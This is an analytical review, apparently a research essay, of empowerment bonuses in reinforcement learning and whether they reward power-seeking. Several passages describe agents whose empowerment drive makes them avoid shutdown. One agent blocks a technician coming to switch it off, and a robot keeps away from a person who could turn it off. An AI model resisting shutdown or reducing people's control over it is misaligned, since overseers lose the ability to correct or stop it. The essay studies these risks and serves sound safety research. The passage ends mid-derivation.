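# Does a bounded, short-horizon empowerment bonus create dangerous power-seeking?

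## What an empowerment bonus is and how it is computed

Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can determine what the agent will later sense. It is measured in bits, using a formula from communication theory in which the agent's actions are the message, its sensors are the receiver, and the world between them is the channel. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. Engineers who train agents by reward have since used it to supplement that reward. The agent gets its ordinary reward for doing the task, plus a small empowerment bonus for being in a position from which it could do many different things.

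An empowerment bonus rewards an agent for having options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) starts from the observation that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Much of the worry about catastrophic AI rests on this tendency, and an empowerment bonus seems to reward it directly. But a typical bonus covers only a few steps, depends on sensors that detect a small part of the world, and is weighted less than the task. People disagree about whether these restrictions make the bonus different in kind or only weaker, and the answer depends on details of definition that are easily confused.

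### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state, and the agent receives a sensor reading, which may show all of that state or only part. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to raise the expected value of

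r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is usually just below 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.99, but only about 0.003 per cent as much if γ = 0.9.

Reinforcement learning works well when rewards come often. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the standard example of a task where rewards are rare. The player must cross rooms and pick up objects before scoring, so an agent that starts out acting more or less at random almost never reaches a reward and has nothing to learn from. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or abilities rather than from success at the task. Some intrinsic rewards encourage the agent to seek novelty or surprise, while empowerment rewards it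 for having control over its environment.

### Information from actions to sensors

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who invented the empowerment measure, had biology in mind. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), they complained that designers had to write a new utility function for every system and task, and they asked whether one function could serve all species and help individuals survive. They noticed that money, rank among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) all widen what one could do next. They summarized the resulting principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

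They also wanted the function to be local. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), explains that a local utility depends only on what lies within a limited time of the present state, so it can give swift feedback. The lookahead was therefore short from the beginning, for a reason unrelated to safety.

To turn the slogan into a number they used two ideas from Claude Shannon's information theory. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount one learns about X, on average, by seeing Y. If X is the toss of a fair coin and Y is a faithful report of it, the mutual information is 1 bit; if Y reports some other coin, it is 0. In symbols,

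I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y|X) is what remains of it for someone who knows X. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing X could achieve. It is a property of the line, whatever anyone happens to send down it.

The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors:

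Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; S′ | s), over all probability distributions on A₁…Aₙ

A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions, where n is the lookahead, and S′ is the sensor reading after the last action. In the basic version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and doesn't adjust it to what it senses along the way.

Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures an agent's potential to affect the world. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that the action distribution that achieves this maximum is different from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows when it acts. The agent calculates how it could affect the world but need not carry out any of those actions, so its empowerment at a crossroads is the same whether it sits still or moves around there.

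Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the mutual information, H(S′) − H(S′|A), as a combination of variety and controllability. H(S′) grows with the variety of readings that may follow, and subtracting H(S′|A) removes the variety that the actions don't determine. Random static on a screen adds the same amount to both terms, so it doesn't increase the bonus. This is relevant to the noisy-TV problem, in which an exploring agent is drawn to randomness it can learn nothing from.

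### Counting reachable states

If the outcome of every action is certain, H(S′|A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about in n actions. Two end states that produce the same sensor reading count as one.

The first worked example in the 2005 paper is an agent on an infinite square grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. Within n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which form a diamond around its starting point.

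| Lookahead n | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) | n·log₂5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 11.61 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 23.22 |
| 100 | 20,201 | 14.30 | 232.19 |

Extending the lookahead from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of reachable cells by about 90 but adds only six and a half bits, because empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures. Each doubling of that number adds one bit, whether from two to four or from one million to two million.

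Empowerment counts only the effects an agent can sense, so a movable object raises it only if the agent can sense the object. Klyubin and his co-authors placed a box on the grid, let the agent push it, and gave the agent a sensor for the box's position as well as its own. Five-step empowerment near the box rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent could now also choose where the box ended up. Without the box sensor, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

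The lowest possible empowerment is zero, which an agent has when all its action sequences lead to the same reading. The 2005 paper uses this value to represent death, because once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect. An agent that someone has switched off also has 0 bits. Shutdown therefore scores lowest by definition, even if the designer adds no penalty for it to the reward. Salge and colleagues accordingly write of "a natural drive for death aversion" in agents that maximise empowerment.

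At the top there are two ceilings. An agent with |A| actions has only |A|ⁿ sequences to choose among, so it can convey at most n·log₂|A| bits, the figure in the last column of the table. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the same limit for a more generous version of empowerment, in which the agent may react to what it senses along the way. The other ceiling comes from the sensor. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the reading, and a sensor with |S| possible readings has an entropy of at most log₂|S|. Hence

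0 ≤ Eₙ(s) ≤ the smaller of n·log₂|A| and log₂|S|

A machine that senses the world through a single byte can have at most 8 bits of empowerment, however large the effects of its actions. The maze in the 2005 paper has 100 cells and a sensor for position, which limits empowerment to log₂100, or 6.64 bits. With a lookahead of 10, the best cell already has 6.41 bits, so a longer lookahead could add less than a quarter of a bit there.

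With cameras, the action ceiling sets the limit instead. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has a ceiling of 400 bits, far more than five actions over five steps could fill. If the sensor reading is continuous, the sensor may impose no finite ceiling. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor in its model partly to keep the capacity finite.

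### The bonus and its two horizons

The bonus itself is simple to write down:

r = r_task + β·Eₙ(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent's latest action led to, and β is the weight, which the designers choose. The agent receives this sum at each step instead of the task reward alone.

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) implemented something close to the most modest form of a bounded, short-horizon empowerment bonus. Their agents moved through small grid worlds of rooms, doors and keys, saw a seven-by-seven square of tiles mostly in front of them, and earned a task reward of 1 only when they reached the goal. The researchers added β times an approximation of one-step empowerment to this reward.

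Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that simply adding empowerment to the reward can keep an agent from ever leaving a high-empowerment state. They instead train a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere along a trajectory, past or future, and give the policy credit for that prediction, so the agent loses nothing by moving on. They also reduce the bonus's weight steadily to zero by the middle of training, which worked better than a constant weight. Simply adding the bonus is harder to defend as safe, because the agent keeps collecting it for as long as it keeps its options.

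The lookahead n is the number of actions over which empowerment is computed. It is different from the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent adds up its rewards, including the bonus. The discount factor or the length of the episode sets the planning horizon. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) describe agents with short and long planning horizons, though they use "planning horizon" to mean the lookahead. Their simplest agent is greedy and takes whichever action leads to the highest expected empowerment at the next step. They suggest, as a natural extension, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over the long term, using the same few-step measure.

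The two agents can behave very differently. Suppose both have n = 5 and stand deep in a long corridor that opens into a wide hall. In the corridor each can reach 11 cells, which gives 3.46 bits; in the open hall each could reach 61 cells, which would give 5.93 bits. All the cells deep in the corridor have the same score, so the greedy agent has no reason to move in either direction. The agent with the long planning horizon, if it knows about the hall, has a reason to go there even if the walk takes far more than five steps, as long as discounting does not cancel the gain.

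The argument that the bonus is harmless depends on a short lookahead, local sensors and a small weight. These limits are not part of the definition of empowerment. Designers add them, sometimes only because longer lookaheads take too much computation. Rather than using a short lookahead, Garg and colleagues' estimator measures control over a future state drawn at a random time, on average 99 steps away at their discount factor of 0.99, with no maximum distance. The measure still cannot exceed log₂50, or 5.64 bits, because the agent chooses among 50 learned skills.

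### When empowerment must be estimated

For small worlds, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly adjusting the distribution over action sequences until the mutual information stops rising. It has to consider every sequence, and with five actions there are 3,125 sequences at n = 5 and almost ten million at n = 10. It also requires the probability of each outcome, which a learning agent seldom knows.

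Mohamed and Rezende replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that a neural network can learn. They began from the other way of splitting the mutual information, with A now standing for the whole action sequence:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s)

The last term is the uncertainty about what the agent did for an observer who sees only where it started and where it ended. Its exact value depends on the true probability of each action sequence given the two end points, which is unknown. So they trained a network q, the decoder, to guess the sequence from those end points. No decoder can do better on average than the true probabilities, and therefore

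I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log q(A|S′, s)]

where E[…] stands for an average over action sequences and their outcomes. The bound is exact only if the decoder matches the true probabilities. Training alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the distribution over action sequences so as to raise the bound, while another network learns to output the resulting value for any state directly.

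They tested the bound at a lookahead of five in worlds of at most 400 states, where exact values were available. The estimated and exact maps showed high and low empowerment in the same places. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 1.00 and R², a measure of fit, was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates rose and fell with the exact values but were somewhat off in magnitude. This error doesn't matter for a greedy agent with no other reward, but it does for an agent that weighs the bonus against a task, because it acts like a change in β.

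Estimates can also fail more seriously. Belikov (2026) shows in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that if a reward is built on a learned model that guesses actions, its average is no more than the information the current policy sends, which is no more than empowerment. The estimate therefore falls if the model guesses poorly or the policy leaves its options unused. Massari and colleagues compared the errors of two predictors, only one of which received the agent's last action, and they list three assumptions under which the difference tracks empowerment. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) needs novelty rewards at the start of training to get reasonable estimates.

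Estimators can also overestimate empowerment. When Garg and colleagues adapted four other estimators to recorded data, one gave its maximum value almost everywhere and another was, in their words, "virtually unbounded". An empowerment bonus is therefore not automatically bounded. True empowerment has upper limits, but the agent pursues a learned estimate, which has only the limits its designers build in.

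### What would count as dangerous

In the broad sense, power-seeking is choosing actions because they increase or preserve one's ability to achieve many different goals. Almost any competent agent does some of it. Mohamed and Rezende's experiments, where empowerment was the only motive, include two examples that are not alarming. In one, the state of greatest empowerment was near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door it opened. In the other, an agent laid bricks to keep flowing lava out of its corridor.

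*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that an agent's empowerment can rise either because the agent moves to a better state or because something changes the agent or its environment. Building the brick wall against the lava changes the environment. If the lava were replaced by a technician coming to switch the machine off, and the agent had a world model (a learned predictor of what its actions will lead to) that included the switch, the agent would have the same reason to build the wall. It would then be preserving its own options by taking away people's ability to switch it off.

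The number of bits alone does not reflect that difference. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the definition of empowerment does not include goals, and an agent can have a very large capacity to affect things that are irrelevant to any goal someone might have. Empowerment also differs in this way from POWER, which Alexander Turner and co-authors defined using the value an agent could obtain across many reward functions.

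Dangerous power-seeking here means that an agent gains or protects its own options by reducing those of people, when the task reward alone would not have led it to do so. For instance, it might take resources people depend on or remove their ability to correct, stop or replace it. Open-ended option maximisation, the pursuit of options without limits on time, place or means, would routinely lead a sufficiently capable agent to do this. The outcome is less obvious for an agent trained on r_task + β·Eₙ(s′), with a lookahead of a few steps, sensors that cover its immediate surroundings, and a weight β small enough that the task normally dominates. Could this agent realistically meet a situation in which the bonus causes it to choose a policy that does not leave people in control, when it would otherwise have chosen one that does? If the designers remove the bonus before deployment, does the trained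 agent still prefer the policy that does not leave people in control?

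## The case that a bounded bonus is only an aid to exploration

The argument that the bonus is harmless starts from its purpose, which is to help an agent learn when rewards are scarce. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that classical exploration methods are too inefficient when feedback is sparse. In epsilon-greedy exploration, for example, the agent takes a random action a fixed share of the time. If the only reward is behind a locked door, the agent has to pick up the key, carry it to the door and open the door largely by luck.

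An empowerment bonus gives the agent something to learn from at every step. Suppose the agent looks one action ahead and can turn left, turn right, step forward, pick something up or wait. Facing a bare wall, it can produce only three different readings, or 1.58 bits, because stepping forward, picking up and waiting all change nothing. On open floor it can produce four, or 2 bits. Beside a key that it can either pick up or walk past, it can produce five, or 2.32 bits. So the agent has a reason to leave the wall and approach the key long before it first opens the door, without the designers having to tell it that keys matter.

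The incentive is also narrow, because a one-step bonus doesn't reward an effect that takes two steps to appear. Belikov gives the example of an agent that makes two yes-or-no choices and then sees a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. If the agent doesn't remember its first choice, neither choice alone predicts the next reading, so the one-step measure is zero both times, although the two choices together carry 1 bit. Persuading an operator or accumulating money takes far more than two steps, or even five, and the agent's sensors can't detect much of the result. A defender of the bonus would say that the measure can't detect such gains, so the bonus can't reward them.

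The bonus is also meant to be small, so that it guides the agent mainly where the task reward does not. Designers can shrink it further as training proceeds. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight on an intrinsic reward to decay over time, and warns that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Designers therefore have a reason to remove the bonus even apart from safety.

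On this view, people fear empowerment bonuses because of the name. Political power is authority over other people, or control of things they need. The agent alone on the empty grid has no power over anyone, yet it has 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment. A dimmer switch with 64 distinguishable settings would give its user 6 bits, also without giving them power over anyone.

### Grid worlds and pendulums

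The early experiments fit this modest view fairly well. Mohamed and Rezende gave their agents a lookahead of five actions, images of the world as input, and no task reward. In an empty room, empowerment was nearly the same everywhere except close to the walls. A fixed box lowered it nearby, while a box that the agent could push raised it. In a simulated chase, the agent and predator were spheres rolling on a surface, and a capture moved the agent to a random place. The agent learned to escape, as expected, since a random relocation makes its actions poor predictors of where it will end up.

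They also derived a link between empowerment and exploration. Empowerment is defined as a maximum over probability distributions on action sequences. In a deterministic world, the maximizing distribution gives each sequence a probability proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of sequences that end in the same state. Sampling from it reaches every attainable end state with equal probability, whereas choosing sequences uniformly at random favors states that many sequences lead to. But their agents did not choose actions from this distribution, and the agents had no task, so we can't tell from the experiments whether empowerment helps an agent learn one.

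Massari and colleagues tested that directly in three small worlds. In the first, the agent had to pass through three rooms with closed doors. In the second, it had to find a key and unlock a door. In the third, it had to fetch a key from behind one door, open a second door, and pick up a ball. They compared a standard learner with no bonus, the same learner with a novelty bonus (based on how badly a neural network compressed and reconstructed the current reading), and the same learner with an empowerment bonus. They approximated one-step empowerment as the difference in error between a predictor that was given the agent's action and one that wasn't. The bonus weight was 0.0001 in the first two worlds and 0.0000125 in the third. At a weight of 0.0001, an agent would need one unit of bonus at each of 10,000 steps to match the reward for reaching the goal once.

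The table gives the average number of steps, over ten training runs, before an agent first succeeded consistently. The researchers entered ten million steps for any run that never succeeded consistently.

| World | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Key and locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Key, two doors and ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

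In the three rooms, the empowerment bonus cut learning time to a tenth, though the novelty bonus did even better. In the world with the key and locked door, the empowerment bonus made no detectable difference. In the last world, the empowerment agent was quickest, but its advantage over the learner with no bonus is doubtful. The reported p-value of 0.041 comes from a one-sided test, and the researchers chose the direction of their tests after looking at the training curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. They call the results preliminary, which seems right, since the empowerment bonus convincingly beat having no bonus in only one of the three worlds.

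Empowerment can also stabilise a body. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, worked with agents too weak to force a machine into position. For small actions, empowerment then reduces to a formula for a noisy communication line:

E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with σᵢ ≥ 0 and Σσᵢ = P

P is the total power available for the agent's actions, σᵢ is the part used to push in direction i, and ρᵢ measures how strongly the later state responds to that push. Empowerment is therefore highest where small pushes make the most difference. For a pendulum, that is the upright position, where a slight push decides which way it falls.

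With a lookahead of half a second and no task reward, their agent swung a hanging pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds, brought it upright and kept it there. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart. The agent had the equations of motion from the start, so it had nothing to discover, and the result is about control rather than exploration. The result also slightly weakens the case for relying on a short lookahead as a safeguard, because the agent always chose the action that most increased its empowerment at the next moment, yet those choices produced a manoeuvre 26 times as long as the lookahead.

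### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAIMAN*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to push a box to a target. The robot received the task reward only when the box reached the target. The bonus was the mutual information between the robot's next movement command and the box's next position, estimated from 64 sampled commands. The researchers describe this one-step causal influence as a conceptual lower bound on empowerment. It is close to zero when the robot is too far away to move the box, so the bonus draws the robot towards the box and into positions from which it can push. The robot needed less experience to learn the task than robots trained with the alternatives they tested. The trained policy then worked on a real robot without further training, including when steering a box around an obstacle.

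This is probably the best example of a bonus that is only an aid. The designers gave the bonus only for influence over one object, a box. Above a threshold, the bonus's weight rose with the robot's influence over the box, so the bonus grew faster than the influence itself. That is harmless with a box, but it means that the slow, logarithmic growth of empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent's reward will grow slowly, because designers who want faster learning can offset it by raising the weight.

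*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) combined empowerment with a learned model of which variables affect which and a separate curiosity reward. One version of this method earned the highest reward in simulated chemical, physical and manipulation environments, but the comparison with rival methods does not isolate empowerment's contribution.

Garg and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, although their measure is not a short-horizon one. They tested the bonus in nine settings, each pairing a task with a set of recorded experience. The tasks were steering a simulated four-legged "ant" through a maze, guiding a point through a maze with teleporters, having the ant push a ball to a goal, and moving a cube with a robot arm. The bonus improved learning in five settings (both cube settings, two of the three ant mazes and one of the two teleporter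 mazes) and made little difference in the other four, including both ball-pushing settings. In several tasks, combining it with a novelty bonus also worked better than using the novelty bonus alone.

They ran each setting five times and reported the best of three weights for each, so the finding that the bonus never hurt performance applies to weights tuned for the task. With the cube, the middle weight worked best and the smallest helped only slightly. They advise choosing a weight that draws the agent to high-empowerment states without dominating its objective. The defenders recommend much the same, but the aim here is better performance.

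In these experiments, a bonus for control, or for influence over a chosen object, sometimes made learning much faster when rewards were rare and sometimes had no effect.

### Whether the bonus rewards exploration at all

It is less clear that the bonus rewards exploration. Massari and colleagues recount an early objection that maximising empowerment doesn't imply maximising information gain, the improvement of the agent's model of the world. The reply they report was that an agent needs an accurate model to control what it will sense, so pursuing control would lead it to improve its model.

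Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that the reply fails in at least one simple world. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses either to inspect the machine or to play with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the machine's display off. Playing keeps the display responsive to the machine's buttons but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent already knows how the display works, so playing teaches it nothing that inspecting would not. Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the lookahead ends on a reading from the live display, and zero when it ends on the alarm or a dark display. Every policy that maximises empowerment therefore skips the inspection. This holds for any fixed lookahead, whether the reward is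 averaged over the long run or discounted.

The proof concerns agents that pursue empowerment alone and do so perfectly, not agents that receive a small empowerment bonus alongside a task reward. The researchers also say that it doesn't describe what an agent might learn before reaching its final policy, which is the learning an exploration bonus is meant to improve. The proof is therefore compatible with every positive result above. But it does undermine the claim that the bonus is only an aid to exploration. Designers add the bonus to encourage exploration, but it rewards control, and in some worlds an agent gets more control by learning less.

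The experiments cannot settle whether that matters for safety, because most of their worlds contained no people, no off-switch and nothing harmful to control. The predator in Mohamed and Rezende's chase was the nearest thing to another party with its own interests. In a maze with a key and a door, an agent that would disable an off-switch behaves exactly like one that wouldn't. The researchers measured learning speed and task success, which was reasonable for their purposes, but the absence of harmful behaviour in their results is hardly evidence of safety. A relevant test would place an off-switch within the agent's lookahead, give the agent a way to block it, and compare training with and without the bonus.

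### Steering away from irreversible states

A stronger claim is that empowerment makes agents safer. An agent that has fallen into a pit or jammed its arm can do very little, so its empowerment is low. An agent that values empowerment will therefore avoid such states without its designers having to list the dangers in advance. In Garg and colleagues' estimates, empowerment peaks at the junctions of a maze, falls off in the dead ends, and collapses at the entrance to a one-way teleporter, where the agent cannot control where it will come out. Belikov suggests extending the idea to energy. If a low battery makes an agent's movements unreliable, its empowerment falls as the battery drains, which gives it a reason to recharge in time.

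Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a safety method based on this. It would penalize the robot for any move into a state of low empowerment, heavily early in training, when the robot knows least, and more lightly once it has basic skills. Rifel plans to start with an inverted pendulum and then use a robot arm that picks up and places objects in a workspace with forbidden zones, counting collisions, recoveries and successful placements. The paper contains expected results rather than findings, and Rifel expects the penalty to reduce safety violations significantly.

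Low empowerment and irreversibility differ, however. Suppose a robot with the same moves, sensor and five-step lookahead as the grid agent is on a large floor that ends in a sheer drop. In the middle of the floor, its empowerment is 5.93 bits. In the last row before the drop, it can reach 36 cells or end up wrecked at the bottom, and these 37 outcomes give 5.21 bits. At the bottom it has 0 bits. The bonus discourages the robot from approaching the edge, and far more strongly from going over, as the safety claim requires.

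If the robot instead survives the drop and lands on an equally large second floor, from which it can never climb back, its empowerment there is again 5.93 bits. At the edge it is also 5.93 bits, because the robot can reach 25 cells on the lower floor as well as 36 on the upper one. The drop is still irreversible, but the bonus gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Empowerment penalises having few options, and many irreversible acts leave the agent with at least as many options as before. If the robot breaks something that its sensors don't register, its empowerment stays the same.

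The forbidden zones in Rifel's plan raise a similar difficulty. An arm may be able to move as freely inside a forbidden zone as outside it, so empowerment can protect the robot's ability to act without protecting whatever the zone is there to protect. The plan also includes explicit penalties near boundaries, and these would presumably have to keep the arm out.

The safety claim also conflicts with the argument that the bonus is harmless because it is small and has a short horizon. If a trap closes twenty steps after the decisive move, a five-step measure cannot detect it when the agent makes that move. To steer an agent away from such traps, engineers must lengthen the lookahead or have the agent plan over a long run of future bonuses. They may also have to increase the weight, since Rifel expects higher weights to make learning safer but slower. A bonus that kept a robot out of most dead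 ends would therefore no longer be the small, local one that defenders describe. The same measure also counts being switched off as a dead end.

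## The case that the bonus rewards power-seeking in itself

Most arguments that AI systems will seek power treat power as a means to some other goal. A robot that fetches coffee may learn to resist shutdown because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Whether it does depends on its goal and circumstances, and Turner and his co-authors proved theorems about how common this effect is across goals. Critics of the empowerment bonus don't need to show that the agent's task makes power useful, because the bonus rewards the agent directly for having options. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its options even if its task gives it none.

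If two policies earn the same task reward over a whole run, the one that keeps more empowerment along the way scores higher, whether the weight β is 1 or 0.0001. The weight determines how much task reward the agent would give up for empowerment, but it doesn't change the ranking when no task reward is at stake, either because two routes do the job equally well or because the job is finished. Once the coffee is on the desk, a robot rewarded only for delivering that cup gains nothing more by staying on, but a robot with the bonus can still earn more reward. Noise in training may hide a reward of 0.0001 per bit, but designers can't safely rely on that.

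On this view, the short lookahead, local sensors and small weight change only how strongly the bonus rewards power-seeking, because none of them makes having fewer options score higher than having more. Defenders can fairly reply that this difference may be large enough to prevent dangerous power-seeking. The best evidence against relying on that reply comes from researchers who favour empowerment and were not trying to show that it is dangerous.

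### Agents that rebuild their world

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a small three-dimensional block world inspired by *Minecraft*. Each turn it could move in one of four directions, take or place a block in any of the six adjacent positions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It had no task, and it chose whichever action led to the state with the highest estimated empowerment. The agent looked 15 actions ahead. With 12 possible actions per turn, there are about 15 quadrillion such sequences, so the researchers sampled 1,000 at random and counted the different positions where the agent would end up.

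The first world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. The researchers ran it for 1,000 turns with three kinds of body. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent dug down and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

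This weakens the case for using local sensors as a limit. The only sensor reading that counted towards empowerment was the agent's own position, so it moved earth only because doing so changed where it could go. Restricting the sensor restricts which effects earn a reward, but the agent may still change anything that helps to produce those effects, provided its world model includes them. Here the agent had a perfect world model.

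Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the builder's place. The climbing agent and the flying agent each built a world in which it had more empowerment than the other would have had. Nobody else lived in these worlds, so nobody lost anything, but the empowerment measure gave the builder no reason to consider anyone else's options.

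In a second world, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of the land. Touching the lava killed the agent, reducing its empowerment to zero. Within 50 turns, the agent had typically picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It did this without planning the crossing, by comparing only the states one action away. Picking up the block gave it more options, and so did placing it. The experiment shows that an agent choosing one step at a time can build something useful that nobody asked for. It doesn't show that an agent can pursue gains beyond its lookahead, because the whole bridge was well within the 15-step lookahead.

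In the third world, lava spread from one corner every five turns. At first it cut off few of the positions the agent could reach, and the agent barely responded. As the lava came closer, the agent built an island to stand on, sealed itself in a cave and dug tunnels, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It survived in all of the roughly 50 runs. The short lookahead delayed the agent's response but didn't prevent it. By analogy, an agent with an empowerment bonus might ignore a plan to switch it off next week but act against a technician who has just come into the room to do so.

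These agents pursued empowerment alone, so their behaviour says nothing about how small a weight would have kept them at some other job.

### A robot with a person nearby

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) considered people as well as the robot. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Robots can't reliably interpret words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed approximating the laws with three channel capacities. The robot chooses actions that keep all three high.

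| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Protecting people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Obeying people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Self-preservation |

The robot's own empowerment can serve as a proxy for self-preservation because a broken or inactive robot has no empowerment. In one simulation, a safety mechanism shut the robot down whenever it came within a fixed distance of the person, so its empowerment was zero inside that circle. Its empowerment was also low just outside, because the robot could not be sure where the person would step next. A robot maximising its own empowerment would keep its distance from the person because the person could turn it off. If it could better predict the person's movements, the robot could stay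 close without losing as much empowerment, provided it stayed on the side the person was walking away from.

Salge and Polani describe a similar problem from earlier work by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in a dungeon game with a computer-controlled companion. The player could kill the companion with arrows, and the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so the companion always avoided the player's line of fire. The designers reduced this by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would never do anything that left the companion with no empowerment. The companion still valued its survival as much as before, but it no longer expected the player to kill it. A robot that relied on the same assumption would have a reason to stay out of people's reach once it learned that people do switch robots off.

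Salge and Polani write, "Controllability of a specific shared variable in the environment is a limited resource." If one agent has full control of the variable, the other has none. In their simulation, the robot began to lose control over its position exactly where the person began to gain it. They therefore prefer to reward the person's influence on the robot over the robot's influence on the person, so that the robot has no incentive to take control away. Such an incentive comes close to dangerous power-seeking. The robot and the person don't compete over everything, since a robot that opens a locked door may give both more options.

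Salge and Polani considered balancing the three quantities by putting human empowerment strictly first. But some small gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the robot would never act on the other two. The alternative is a weighted sum, which requires someone to choose the weights. In the dungeon game, a companion using such a sum with a two-step lookahead faced two enemies at once. It saved itself first, letting the player take minor damage, and then killed the enemy threatening the player. Salge and Polani defend this order by arguing that a surviving companion may be worth a small injury to the player. They also conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough with a long enough lookahead, since a robot has to keep itself working to keep helping people.

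An ordinary exploration bonus includes only the last row of the table. It rewards the agent for self-preservation without the conditions Asimov attached, so any protection for people has to come from the task reward. Salge and Polani don't recommend this. They expect a robot driven only by its own empowerment to drift away from people unless they offer it something, such as repairs.

They also mention a physical robot that did have another task. Leu and colleagues programmed it to follow a person while maintaining its own empowerment, and it avoided a narrow passage between it and the person because the passage would have restricted its movement. The conflict between the task and the robot's options was mild, and avoiding the passage was sensible for a robot that might get stuck. Still, the conflict occurred on real hardware, in a robot with none of the capabilities that arguments about catastrophe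 assume.

### The argument from universal AI

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, arguing that an ideal learning agent maximises empowerment even without a bonus, and therefore seeks power for its own sake as well as for reward. If they are right, an empowerment bonus would strengthen a drive that sufficiently capable agents already have.

Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect reward-maximiser. AIXI weights every computable environment by its prior plausibility and its fit with experience, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A later variant, Self-AIXI, replaces the exhaustive search with self-prediction. It keeps a weighted mixture of candidate policies, ζ, and gives more weight to those that predict its own actions well. Hayashi and Takahashi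 add a penalty to its objective, λ·D(π*‖ζ). Here π* is the optimal policy, λ scales the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree.

The derivation then uses the decoder bound on empowerment that Mohamed and Rezende made practical. Let z be the agent's next k actions and h the history after them. Variational empowerment is the average of log[q(z|h)/p(z)] for the best available decoder q, where p(z) is the probability of the sequence before the agent acts. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p(z|h) splits the average into two parts:

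variational empowerment = I(z; h) − D(p(z|h)‖q(z|h))

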